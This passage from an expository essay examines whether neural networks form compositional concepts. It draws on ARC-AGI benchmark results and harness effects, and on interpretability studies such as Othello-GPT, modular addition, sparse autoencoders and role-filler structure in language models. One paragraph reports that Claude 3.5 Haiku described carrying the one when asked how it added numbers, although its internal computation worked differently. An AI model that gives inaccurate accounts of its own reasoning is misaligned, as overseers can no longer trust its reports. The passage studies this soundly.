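where $x_i$ is the first grid of a pair and $y_i$ the second. Because the examples include their own answers, the system can detect mistakes without human help. A program that merely lists the examples also meets the condition, as o3-mini's programs did on the scattered letter grids. But it gives no answer for the new grid, so the system needs some way of finding a more general program.

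*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one top-ranked entry. Several copies of an open language model write and test programs in separate workspaces, and a further step inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22 per cent on the public leaderboard, without internet access and on limited hardware.

Systems of this kind are part network and part program, but a purely symbolic system can also solve some of the puzzles. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger's program search, which uses no neural network, scored 13.33 per cent on version 2's public puzzles. When they combined it with NVARC's network from 2025, the combined system scored 31.53 per cent on the competition leaderboard. A modest score on ARC-AGI therefore doesn't prove that a system has learned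 concepts, because a search through hand-made concepts can also achieve one.

### Games without instructions

In version 3, released in March 2026, the solver also has to find the examples. Each puzzle is a small game on a 64-by-64 grid with up to 16 colours. The solver can press a few keys or click on a cell, but nobody explains what these actions do or how to win. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what earlier ones introduced, so the games test composition as well as discovery. They contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green meaning "go".

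The designers also tested the games for novelty by writing programs to solve them. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The other 110 are private, harder, and deliberately unlike the public ones.

The score depends on how quickly a player learns. If a typical successful person needs $h$ moves to finish a level and the model needs $a$, the model earns

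$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

for that level, with a small bonus for beating the person. Later levels count for more. A model that finished every level but used three times as many moves as people would score only 11 per cent, so a low score can mean slow learning as well as no learning. The human standard also needs some care. The Foundation says that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, but this means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it.

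At the launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50 per cent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40, GPT-5.4 0.20 and Grok 4.20 0.10. Finishing only the first of five levels as efficiently as people do earns about 7 per cent, so these models rarely completed even the introductory level that efficiently.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common failures in these two later models. They noticed what an action did in one place but could not turn that into a rule for the whole game. They mistook the game for one they knew from training. They also sometimes finished a level without learning how, so the success did not help them on the next. The analysis covered 160 runs, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, and both models scored below 1 per cent.

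These failures match the critics' description of networks rather well, but the newest models soon overcame them. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the scores of many models, including these:

| Model (2026) | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6, September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, September | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
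| Inkling 2 Small, November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| GPT-6.2, November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small have nearly equal scores on the first two versions but differ by almost 70 points on the third. Finding a rule by experiment evidently takes a different ability from finding one in examples that someone else has chosen. Part of the gap may come from the harness, the software around each model, since the list does not separate scores by harness.

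### Rules in a private shorthand

GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the GPT-6 models, used fewer moves than the median tested person on 96 per cent of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It averaged 51.7 per cent fewer moves per level, Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*.

According to the Foundation, Astra did this by turning each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and developing its own shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. This method bears directly on the dispute about symbols. With it, Astra turned local effects into general rules, which the models from the spring could not do.

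The presence of a rule in the notes does not prove that Astra used it to choose its moves. One could test this by changing a rule in the notes and checking whether the next moves change to match. Still, the later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones, and it is hard to see how Astra could finish them in half the usual number of moves without something that functions as a rule.

Both sides of the older argument can find some support in this result. Marcus said that this kind of reasoning needs operations over symbols, and Astra's notes appear to use them. Browning and LeCun replied that engineers need not build such operations in, which fits the fact that Astra was not given its shorthand.

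The best open systems work in a similar way but keep more of their rules outside the network. Frieder's system tests a guess about a game with a short series of moves. It records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code in files, which it can consult after earlier moves have dropped out of the model's input. Its weights do not change during play, so everything it learns about a game is in its input and its files. It reached 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard for version 3. Tufa Labs, which won the 2026 competition on that version with 72.56 per cent, had led in June with a small open model that plays by writing and running Python code. According to ARC Prize, the team observed that hand-made tools hurt the model's performance and that letting it improvise worked better.

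### Memory, software and price

Astra achieved its near-perfect score with a harness that preserved its internal reasoning between moves and condensed the record when it grew too long. With the Foundation's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes a model saves, Astra scored 62.7 per cent. The gap has persisted in later models. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100 per cent with its maker's harness and 70.3 with the standard one, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores 97.5 and 49.8. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score on the standard harness, at 81.2 per cent.

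How much credit a model deserves for its score depends on what its harness supplies. In early tests, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but left it at 0.0 on another. Its builders had developed the harness on a small set of public games. The Foundation took the result as evidence that such harnesses contain their designers' insight into particular games, so it keeps custom harnesses off its official leaderboard.

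In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues gave models a method instead of solutions. Their harness has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and use the program to plan its moves. It raised GPT-5.6's score on the public games from 13.33 to 95.35 per cent. The higher score overstates the system's ability, because the public games are easier than the private ones and the procedure reran low-scoring games and kept the better result. But a rise of about 80 points with the same weights shows that the model had abilities it did not use without the harness.

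Astra's harness supplied less than either of these. It added only memory, with no strategy for the games and no instruction to write programs. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same two changes for GPT-5.6. With them, the model finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move, except for a few notes, would also play badly, so the higher score is probably the better estimate of what Astra can learn. The standard score is more useful for comparing companies' models under equal conditions.

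The efficiency score counts moves and ignores the cost of computation. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 private games, or about $340 a game. The Foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 to $21 a game in fees and bonuses. Prices can fall quickly, however. In late 2025 Gemini 3 Pro needed a special harness and about $31 a puzzle to reach 54 per cent on version 2. According to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, competition entries have a computing budget of $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents a puzzle. The best score within that budget is now 91.25 per cent. Neither per-puzzle figure includes the cost of training the models.

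### Right answers from unintended rules

A solver can produce the correct grid without finding the intended rule. In the puzzle about enclosed areas, a language model usually receives the grid as text, with a digit for each colour, such as 2 for red, 3 for green and 4 for yellow. The rule "fill each enclosed area with the number of its border plus one" would give the right answer on every example and on the test, but it would turn the inside of a red shape green, which no person would expect.

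Melanie Mitchell's group has studied this problem most closely. In 2023 Arsenii Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Mitchell released ConceptARC, a set of easier puzzles in the same format. It has ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". The design resembles a test of systematicity, because a solver that has the concept "inside" should solve most of the puzzles that depend on it, while a solver that got one puzzle right by luck should not. People did far better than GPT-4 and the best competition programs of the time.

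By 2025 the leading reasoning models had caught up with people on accuracy. Claas Beger, Mitchell and colleagues therefore asked both models and people to state the rule in words as well (*Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, 2025). When the grids were given as text, some models matched human accuracy, but their rules relied on unintended surface patterns much more often than people's did. When the grids were given as images, the models' accuracy dropped sharply, but they often stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it. Accuracy alone can therefore overstate a model's grasp of a concept with text and understate it with images.

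This is a serious objection to treating version 1 scores as proof of human-like concepts, though an unintended rule that fits every example is still a rule the solver had to find. The objection is weaker for version 3. A rule that fits one level by accident is likely to fail on a later one, where the layout has changed and new mechanics interact with it. A player with the wrong rule would also waste moves, and wasted moves lower the score sharply. But nobody seems to have repeated Beger and colleagues' comparison on the games, so it is unknown how closely Astra's rules match those of human players.

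### Puzzles that training may have covered

Hiding the test puzzles prevents a model from memorising their answers, but it can still be trained on millions of puzzles of the same type. Chollet and colleagues suspect that this happened with versions 1 and 2 of ARC-AGI. Their evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, in its reasoning, correctly matched the number 3 to green and 6 to magenta, although their instructions had mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor any colours. The model had evidently been trained on a great deal of ARC material. They could not tell whether Google had done this on purpose, or how much it had helped.

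Developers could go further by having a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. With enough puzzles, almost any hidden test puzzle would resemble something in training. Chollet and colleagues connect this to a broader limit, arguing that a reasoning model works well only in areas that its training has covered and where something can check its answers, whereas human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in this way.

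A model that has practised on a million puzzles still has to work out the rule of the next one from about three examples, so its success remains evidence that it can find and apply rules. But this contamination invalidates comparisons of efficiency, because the score on the first two versions counts only solved puzzles, without dividing by experience as Chollet's formula does.

Version 3 was supposed to avoid the problem because its private games differ so much from the public ones. Astra had a nearly perfect score on it less than six months after its release. Either training now covers games like these, or the models can reason further beyond their training than Chollet and colleagues thought in January 2026. OpenAI knew the format well by July, when it published its study of the harness, and outsiders cannot check what it trained on. The claim that training covers the games is also hard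 to refute if people make it only after a model succeeds. To test it, someone would have to say in advance which games a model's training covers.

The Foundation considers Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation but says it is not human-level general intelligence. The games are small and predictable, and each has a fixed goal.

### Which claims the scores count against

These results are the strongest evidence against the claim that training does not find compositional structure. Astra had to discover how each game worked and then combine its discoveries in later levels. The Foundation gives the models no tools in its official tests, although a company could be running some that the Foundation can't see. If Astra wrote its rules and followed them itself, the network solved the games alone. Systems like Frieder's also rely on a Python interpreter, so their results are weaker evidence.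 None of this shows that a network can apply a new rule in a single pass without writing anything down. The evidence for that ability, which comes from two-step questions, is much weaker.

The most useful evidence on the claim about data comes from small networks that never train on text. CompressARC, a prize-winning entry of 2025, has 76,000 weights. It starts from random values for every puzzle, trains on that puzzle alone, and solves 20 per cent of version 1's evaluation puzzles. Its design treats rotated and recoloured grids alike, which gives it some of the core knowledge that people bring. The Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million weights, reached 45 per cent on version 1 and 8 per cent on version 2. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde got almost the same score on version 1 by training a small transformer from scratch for an hour and a half on about a thousand puzzles.

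Learning rules of this type therefore does not require trillions of words. But Vakde notes that every concept in the evaluation puzzles also occurs in the training puzzles, so his network had to recombine concepts more than form new ones. The gap with people also remains wide. Two people who tried the original hidden puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent. The gap has been narrowing on the harder version, where Faisal reports that a network with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, has reached 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard.

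These puzzles provide almost no evidence against the claim that networks originate no concepts. A person designed every puzzle and knew its rule, so even a perfect solver only recovers an idea that somebody already had. Astra's shorthand is a small exception at most, because it was a new notation for rules that the designers had written. The Foundation plans to release a fourth version in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

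## What is found inside trained networks

A solver can fill in the right grid by following an unintended rule, and it may be impossible to tell from its answers which rule it followed. Researchers can check this more easily in networks than in people, because they can record every number inside a network and change any of them. Griffiths and colleagues point out that such changes are impractical in people. The findings mainly concern the claim that training does not find compositional structure, and they are mixed.

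### Same answers, different insides

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks to continue patterns of arbitrary words. After "dax wug dax lop fep", the next word should be "lop", because the first three words follow the pattern ABA. After "dax wug wug lop fep", it should be "fep", because the pattern is ABB. In one version of the training data, any word could appear as A or B. In another, half of the words appeared only as A and the other half only as B. A network trained on this second version can find the answer without comparing the words, by copying the fourth word if the third is an A word and the fifth if the third is a B word.

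Both versions led to nearly perfect scores on ordinary test cases, so accuracy could not tell the networks apart. Li and Webb therefore estimated how each network encodes the pattern. They averaged its activity at the third word over many ABA sequences, did the same for ABB, and used the two averages to change the activity $z$ on a new ABA sequence:

$$z \leftarrow z - \bar{e}_{ABA} + \bar{e}_{ABB}$$

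A network that relies on a general encoding of the pattern should now continue the sequence as if it were ABB. Networks did so in 98 per cent of cases when words had appeared in both roles during training, but almost never when each word had appeared in only one.

The edit is a *causal intervention*. The other common method is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read particular information from a network's activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. In the shortcut version, a probe could probably distinguish ABA from ABB easily, because the third word alone reveals the pattern. Its success would then seem to be evidence of an abstract rule, even though the network had only sorted words into two lists.

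Interventions are better evidence that a network uses a feature, but they test only the researcher's hypothesis. A large enough change can also alter the network's output for reasons unrelated to that hypothesis, so a convincing intervention has to produce one predicted answer out of many possible ones.

### Addition on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the most complete account of how a trained network works. It analyses a one-layer transformer that adds numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 = 7. The network received each number as a list of 113 entries, all zero except for a single 1. Any two of these lists differ in the same way, so the input doesn't show that 6 comes after 5. The answers were also 113 unrelated labels. The network was trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums.

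The trained network begins by turning each number into a point on a circle. For a number $a$ it computes

$$\cos(wa), \quad \sin(wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

where $k$ is a whole number. Adding two numbers now amounts to adding two angles, and the middle of the network does this with identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

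The last step gives every candidate answer $c$ a score:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when $c$ is the right answer. With a single value of $k$, the runner-up would score about 0.998, so the margin would be tiny. The network widens the margin by adding the waves for five values of $k$ (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). All five waves peak at the right answer, but their high scores for wrong answers fall in different places and largely cancel out.

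Nanda and colleagues found that this formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network markedly worse, while removing everything else improved it, cutting the loss by 70 per cent. This improvement makes it unlikely that the researchers merely read the formula into the network.

The circular order exists only in the pattern of which pairs go with which answers, so training could have gone the same way if someone had shuffled the names of the 113 symbols. The network recovered this order from less than a third of the table, then answered nearly all of the remaining sums correctly. This is strong evidence against the claim that training does not find compositional structure, though over a very narrow range. It also counts a little against the claim that networks originate no concepts, since no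 example contained a sine or an angle. But the network rediscovered a method that mathematicians have long known.

The internal analysis also explains this network's grokking, its sudden late success on new sums. The network memorised answers for the first 1,400 passes through the data. It built the trigonometric machinery over the next 8,000 passes, while its test score hardly moved. The score jumped only afterwards, as the network discarded the memorised answers. The network went on memorising unless training penalised large weights or applied some similar pressure towards simpler solutions.

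*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes how changes in training settings have led networks to solve the same problem with qualitatively different mechanisms. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that received the numbers as pictures.

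### A board learned from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the player then turns over the trapped discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, known as Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million random legal games. Each move was represented by one of 60 arbitrary symbols. The network received no board, no rules and no information about which squares are neighbours.

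The network's top-ranked next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To rule out memorisation as the explanation, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening squares and trained another copy without any games that began there. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

They then used probes to read the board from the network's activity after each move. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums, misread at least 20 per cent of the squares, not much better than the 27 per cent or so it misread in an untrained network. A probe with one extra layer misread as few as 1.7 per cent in the trained network, but about 26 per cent in the untrained one. This suggests that the more powerful probe had not simply computed the board itself, since it should then have done well on the untrained network too.

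Li and colleagues adjusted the network's activity in small steps until the probe's output changed for one square, for example from a white disc to a black one. They then let the network finish its calculation and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. On 1,000 ordinary positions, the predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On 1,000 positions that legal play can never produce, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. No training game could have contained these positions, so the network must have computed the moves from the state of the individual squares.

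A linear probe can miss a simple representation if it is trained to predict the wrong categories, and this turned out to be why the earlier probe failed. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that a linear probe works well if the categories are "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of "black", "white" and "empty". A disc is black if it is mine and I am playing black, or if it is yours and I am playing white. Colour is therefore a product of two simpler facts, and a linear probe cannot compute a product because it only computes a weighted sum. Simple vector arithmetic on the new categories was also enough to control the network's moves.

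The basic finding also holds in larger models. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) tested seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

### Good predictions without the law behind them

A concept should also be usable in further inferences, and predicting legal moves is only one use of a board. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They assigned every Othello board a 0 or a 1 at random, trained networks further on a small sample of games with these labels, and looked at how the networks labeled other games. Two different lists of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that has learned to base its inferences on the board should give both lists the same label.

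Vafa and colleagues found that transformers that had learned to play Othello were no better than untrained ones at giving identical boards the same label (both scored about 0.70 out of 1), and were worse at giving different boards different labels. The trained networks tended to treat boards alike when the same next moves were legal on them. When the researchers trained a network to write out the whole board, it often got squares wrong, but the board it wrote still had the correct set of legal moves.

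These results are compatible with the intervention by Li and colleagues, who also judged the network by its legal moves. Othello-GPT uses a representation of the squares, but Vafa and colleagues' networks seem to retain mainly what move prediction requires and do not readily transfer it to a new task. Judged by whether they can draw further inferences, these networks have only part of the concept.

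Vafa and colleagues' best-known experiment replaced board games with planets. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict orbits in 10 million simulated sequences. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with more than 99.99 per cent of the variation explained. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

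$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the two bodies, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The predicted forces were poor, even for the planets of our own solar system. To find out what law the network was following, Vafa and colleagues ran a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. It returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, one of them proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. Three of the five did not include distance at all. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

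The strange formulas should not be taken as laws the network had learned, because the search program always returns a formula and will fit the noise when given poor predictions. The comparison is also somewhat unequal, because the comparison model was given every mass. A list of positions contains little information about a planet's own mass, which hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun. But distance can be calculated directly from the positions, and the network did not reliably connect it with force.

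The original task did not reward finding the law. The simulation left out the planets' pull on each other, so each orbit was a simple closed curve, and the network could predict it by continuing the curve. Kepler also predicted orbits without a law of force. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) distinguishes predicting what happens next from capturing the mechanism that determines why. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network that did recover the law of gravity, but its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion. So a network can represent the law, but the failure here supports the claim that ordinary training may not find it.

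### Features and circuits in language models

In large language models, nobody knows in advance which concepts to look for, and single units are a poor guide because many respond to several unrelated things, like the vision unit that responded to cats, foxes and cars. A common explanation is that a model stores more features than it has units by representing each feature as a distinct direction across many units.

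A *sparse autoencoder* is an extra network that tries to separate these directions. It takes the model's activity $x$ at some layer, turns it into a much longer list of feature strengths $z$, and rebuilds the activity from that list:

$$z = f(W_1 x + b_1), \qquad \hat{x} = W_2 z + b_2$$

Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the strengths:

$$|x - \hat{x}|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

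The penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps nearly all strengths at zero for any one input, so the autoencoder has to represent each input with a few features from a large set. People then name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in this way. It responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they increased the feature's strength, the model kept mentioning the bridge whatever the subject was. The feature meets two parts of the definition of a concept, because it covers varied surface forms and affects what the model does.

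The method can mislead in several ways. It never rebuilds the network's activity exactly, so anything that does not fit its scheme well ends up in the error. The researcher chooses the length of the feature list, and a longer list may split one feature into several. The features' names also depend on how a person interprets examples, as they did for the vision unit that looked like a dog detector but responded to a spoon.

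*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) traced how such features affect one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The bridge entity, in this case the state, was thus an interchangeable part of the calculation, as it had become in the small network that learned about Michelle. The model also used a more direct path from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step one in producing the same answer.

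The same study looked at how the model adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described carrying the one, as a textbook would. A model's own account of its method therefore can't replace examining its internals. But Lindsey and colleagues said that their method for doing so gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

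### Variables

Dallas and Texas are common in any language model's training data, so examples that use them don't address Marcus's complaint about operations over variables, which work whatever the variables stand for. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for such operations in the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3. They gave it two examples of an ABA or ABB pattern made from randomly chosen words, followed by an unfinished third example. The model completed the third example correctly 95 per cent of the time.

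They found three groups of attention heads, which are the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position to another.

1. In the early layers, heads at the last word of each example look back to the earlier occurrence of the same word. What they pass on is mainly where in the example it occurred, which marks the last word as an A or a B.
2. In the middle layers, heads at the end of the text look back at how the previous examples ended. If they ended in A, these heads predict another A.
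3. In the later layers, heads look up which word is A in the unfinished example, and the model writes that word.

Suppose the text contains "dax wug dax, lop fep lop, zif mot". The first group marks the final "dax" and the final "lop" as A, the second predicts that A comes next, and the third retrieves A's current value, "zif".

Yang and colleagues tested the first two groups with pairs of texts such as "dax wug dax" and "wug dax dax". Both end in "dax", but it is an A in the first and a B in the second. When they copied the activity of selected heads from one text into the other, the model's preference shifted towards the answer for the other pattern. Since the last word was the same in both texts, the copied activity must have contained the word's role in the pattern. As they switched off the heads with the strongest effects, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. They had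 to switch off almost all of the other heads in the same layers to get the same effect.

This is close to what Marcus asked for, in a network without built-in variables. The match is imperfect because the activity in the first two groups also retained some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this might explain why a language model's reasoning sometimes depends on the subject matter, as human reasoning does. The patterns are also very simple, so the study does not show that more complicated reasoning works the same way.

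Li and Webb's small networks help explain when such variables appear. The table shows how often their intervention switched the network to the other pattern for each variation of the training data.

| Training data | Less varied | More varied |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Size of vocabulary | 50 words: 0% | 500 words or more: near 100% |
| Number of patterns (100 words) | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |

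Variety makes shortcuts less useful, so a network gains more by comparing the words. The network's design mattered much less than variety. A plain network without attention heads reached 100 per cent in all five training runs, though it needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer. Networks with small vocabularies also developed the general encoding, but long after they had reached high accuracy by other means. The small transformers learned only the first of Llama's three stages and applied the pattern by a different method, so the full mechanism may need richer data than these experiments provided.

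### Roles and fillers

Sentences need more than two variables, and a model has to record which word plays which part. Smolensky's tensor products, which can pair colours with shapes, can also do this. They describe any structure as *fillers* in *roles*. In "cats chase dogs", "cats" fills the role of subject and "dogs" the role of object. Leaving out the verb, let the fillers and roles have these vectors:

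$$\text{cats} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}, \quad \text{dogs} = \begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}, \quad \text{subject} = (1, 0), \quad \text{object} = (0, 1)$$

Multiplying each number in a filler by each number in its role gives a small table, and adding the tables gives the sentence:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&3\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

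"Dogs chase cats" gives the same columns in the opposite order. The subject can be read from the first column. The roles in a real network would be less tidy, but the same operation works as long as no role vector is a linear combination of the others.

Smolensky put this forward as a way to design networks. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, published in August, tested whether ordinary networks arrive at it by themselves. They first guess which roles a network might use. Then they fit an equation of the form

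$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

to the network's activity $E$, where $f_i$ and $r_i$ are the fillers and roles, $\otimes$ is the multiplication used above, and $W$ and $b$ stretch and shift the result. Finally they put the equation's output in place of the network's own activity and check whether the rest of the network still gives the right answers.

For ten small recurrent networks that reverse a list of letters, this worked at least 99.98 per cent of the time when each letter's role was its position counted from both ends, but it worked badly when all letters had the same role. Giving every letter the same role worked well for networks that sort letters alphabetically, where the original order is irrelevant, so the equation does not find order in networks whose task doesn't require it.

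McCoy and colleagues then studied seven language models, most closely OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 20 billion weights. They gave it six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar. Even when they replaced its activity for the whole problem, at every layer, its average accuracy fell by no more than 2.4 percentage points on any task. They also edited single parts of this activity. For the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted "polite" in the role of describing the object and added it back in the role of describing the subject. The model then responded as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3 per cent.

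McCoy and colleagues tested whether the model might have a separate, unanalysed feature for every pairing, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object". They left some pairings out when they fitted the equation. For nearly all the networks, the equation still predicted those pairings much better than chance, which would be impossible if each pairing had an arbitrary vector of its own.

These results answer one of Fodor and Pylyshyn's points from 1988 quite directly. In their diagrams, the node for "A and B" could activate the node for "A" but did not contain it. In GPT-OSS, the representation of the whole contains its parts, in the sense that subtracting a part changes the model's behaviour to match.

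Because the match is only approximate, McCoy and colleagues do not conclude that the model simply runs a symbol system. They trained decoders to rebuild a complex sentence from a model's activity at the full stop. For GPT-OSS, a decoder got 71 per cent of sentences exactly right from the model's own activity and 96 per cent from the fitted equation. They take this to mean that the model contains a noisy version of an exact structure. That may be so, but the equation starts from the actual words and positions, so it can also restore information the model had lost. A good fit shows that the equation captures what the network uses, but the equation may also contain more.

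The method also depends on the researchers' guesses about roles, and it describes the finished representation without explaining how the network builds it. More importantly, a compositional representation does not guarantee success on new combinations. McCoy and colleagues illustrate this with an old model that stores one vector per word. Its vectors roughly follow the rule that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen". But if "queen" had never occurred in the training text, training would not have shaped its vector and the rule would fail for it. A network might have well-structured representations for the combinations in its training data and poor ones for the rest. This could explain why networks with compositional representations still fail on tests like the "jump" split.

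### When structure and performance come apart

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, compared the two kinds of evidence directly. Their questions are about how an adjective changes the meaning of a noun. For example, a red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal. Similarly, setting a new record means setting a record, but arresting an alleged thief may not mean arresting a thief. Another test checks whether a model mistakes a turncoat for a kind of coat.

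Dhar and colleagues tested twelve models with between 2 and 14 billion weights, from families such as Llama 2 and Gemma 2. The models' scores varied greatly. On questions like the one about the thief, the smaller Llama 2 model scored 78 out of 100, but the version trained to follow instructions scored 18. Larger models often did no better than smaller ones. Yet the researchers could detect the relevant information in every model's internal activity at well above chance, and these results changed little from one version to another. They conclude that the models reliably encode compositional information but do not consistently turn it into right answers.

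Both halves of this comparison have weaknesses. Three of the twelve models score exactly 78.49 on the first test, and five score exactly 33.33 on the elephant test, probably because these models gave one answer to nearly every question. If so, the large drop after instruction training may reflect a new default answer more than a lost ability. The trained probe might succeed by learning that "alleged" usually goes with "no", even if the model had not combined the adjective with the noun. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the models use the information the probe detects. The study is a good reason not to infer performance from a probe, but weak evidence that the models had composed the meanings and then failed to use them.

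Conversely, a network can perform perfectly with poor internal structure. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared small networks that draw the same picture. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour. One set came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The other set had the same design but was trained by gradient descent to reproduce those pictures.

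The two networks produced almost identical pictures of a skull, but changing their weights had very different effects. In the bred network, changing one weight could open and close the mouth, and changing another could make an eye wink. In the trained network, such changes mostly distorted the picture in ways with no clear meaning. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation *fractured*, because it splits one regularity, such as the skull's symmetry, into disconnected pieces, and *entangled*, because unrelated parts of the picture affect one another. They suggest that large models may have the same fault, which could limit their ability to generalise and produce new ideas.

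For large models this is still a hypothesis. The trained network had to reproduce only one picture, so it gained nothing from parts that could also have drawn other skulls. Li and Webb's results suggest that we should expect poor structure from training on so little variety. The bred network came from a long process in which people kept choosing pictures that could change in interesting ways. The experiment does show that a badly organised network can produce a perfect output. It is harder to measure how badly organised language models are in this way, because nobody has bred a language model to compare them with.

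## Comparison with human learners

The claim that networks form concepts but need far more data than people is hard to test fairly, because nobody can raise a child on a measured amount of data. Researchers have instead trained networks on what a single child saw and heard. The results also interest psychologists, who have long disagreed about whether general-purpose learning is enough for a child to start learning about words and objects or some knowledge must be inborn.

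### Words from one child's camera

Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained a model on 61 hours of recordings from a head-mounted camera that a child called Sam sometimes wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours, about 1 per cent of Sam's waking hours in that period, gave 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

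The model learns in the same way as CLIP, the image-text model. One network turns a frame into a vector $v$, and another turns an utterance into a vector $u$ by averaging the vectors of its words. For a batch of $N$ frames and the utterances that went with them, training lowers

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \log \frac{e^{\,v_i \cdot u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\,v_i \cdot u_j/\tau}}$$

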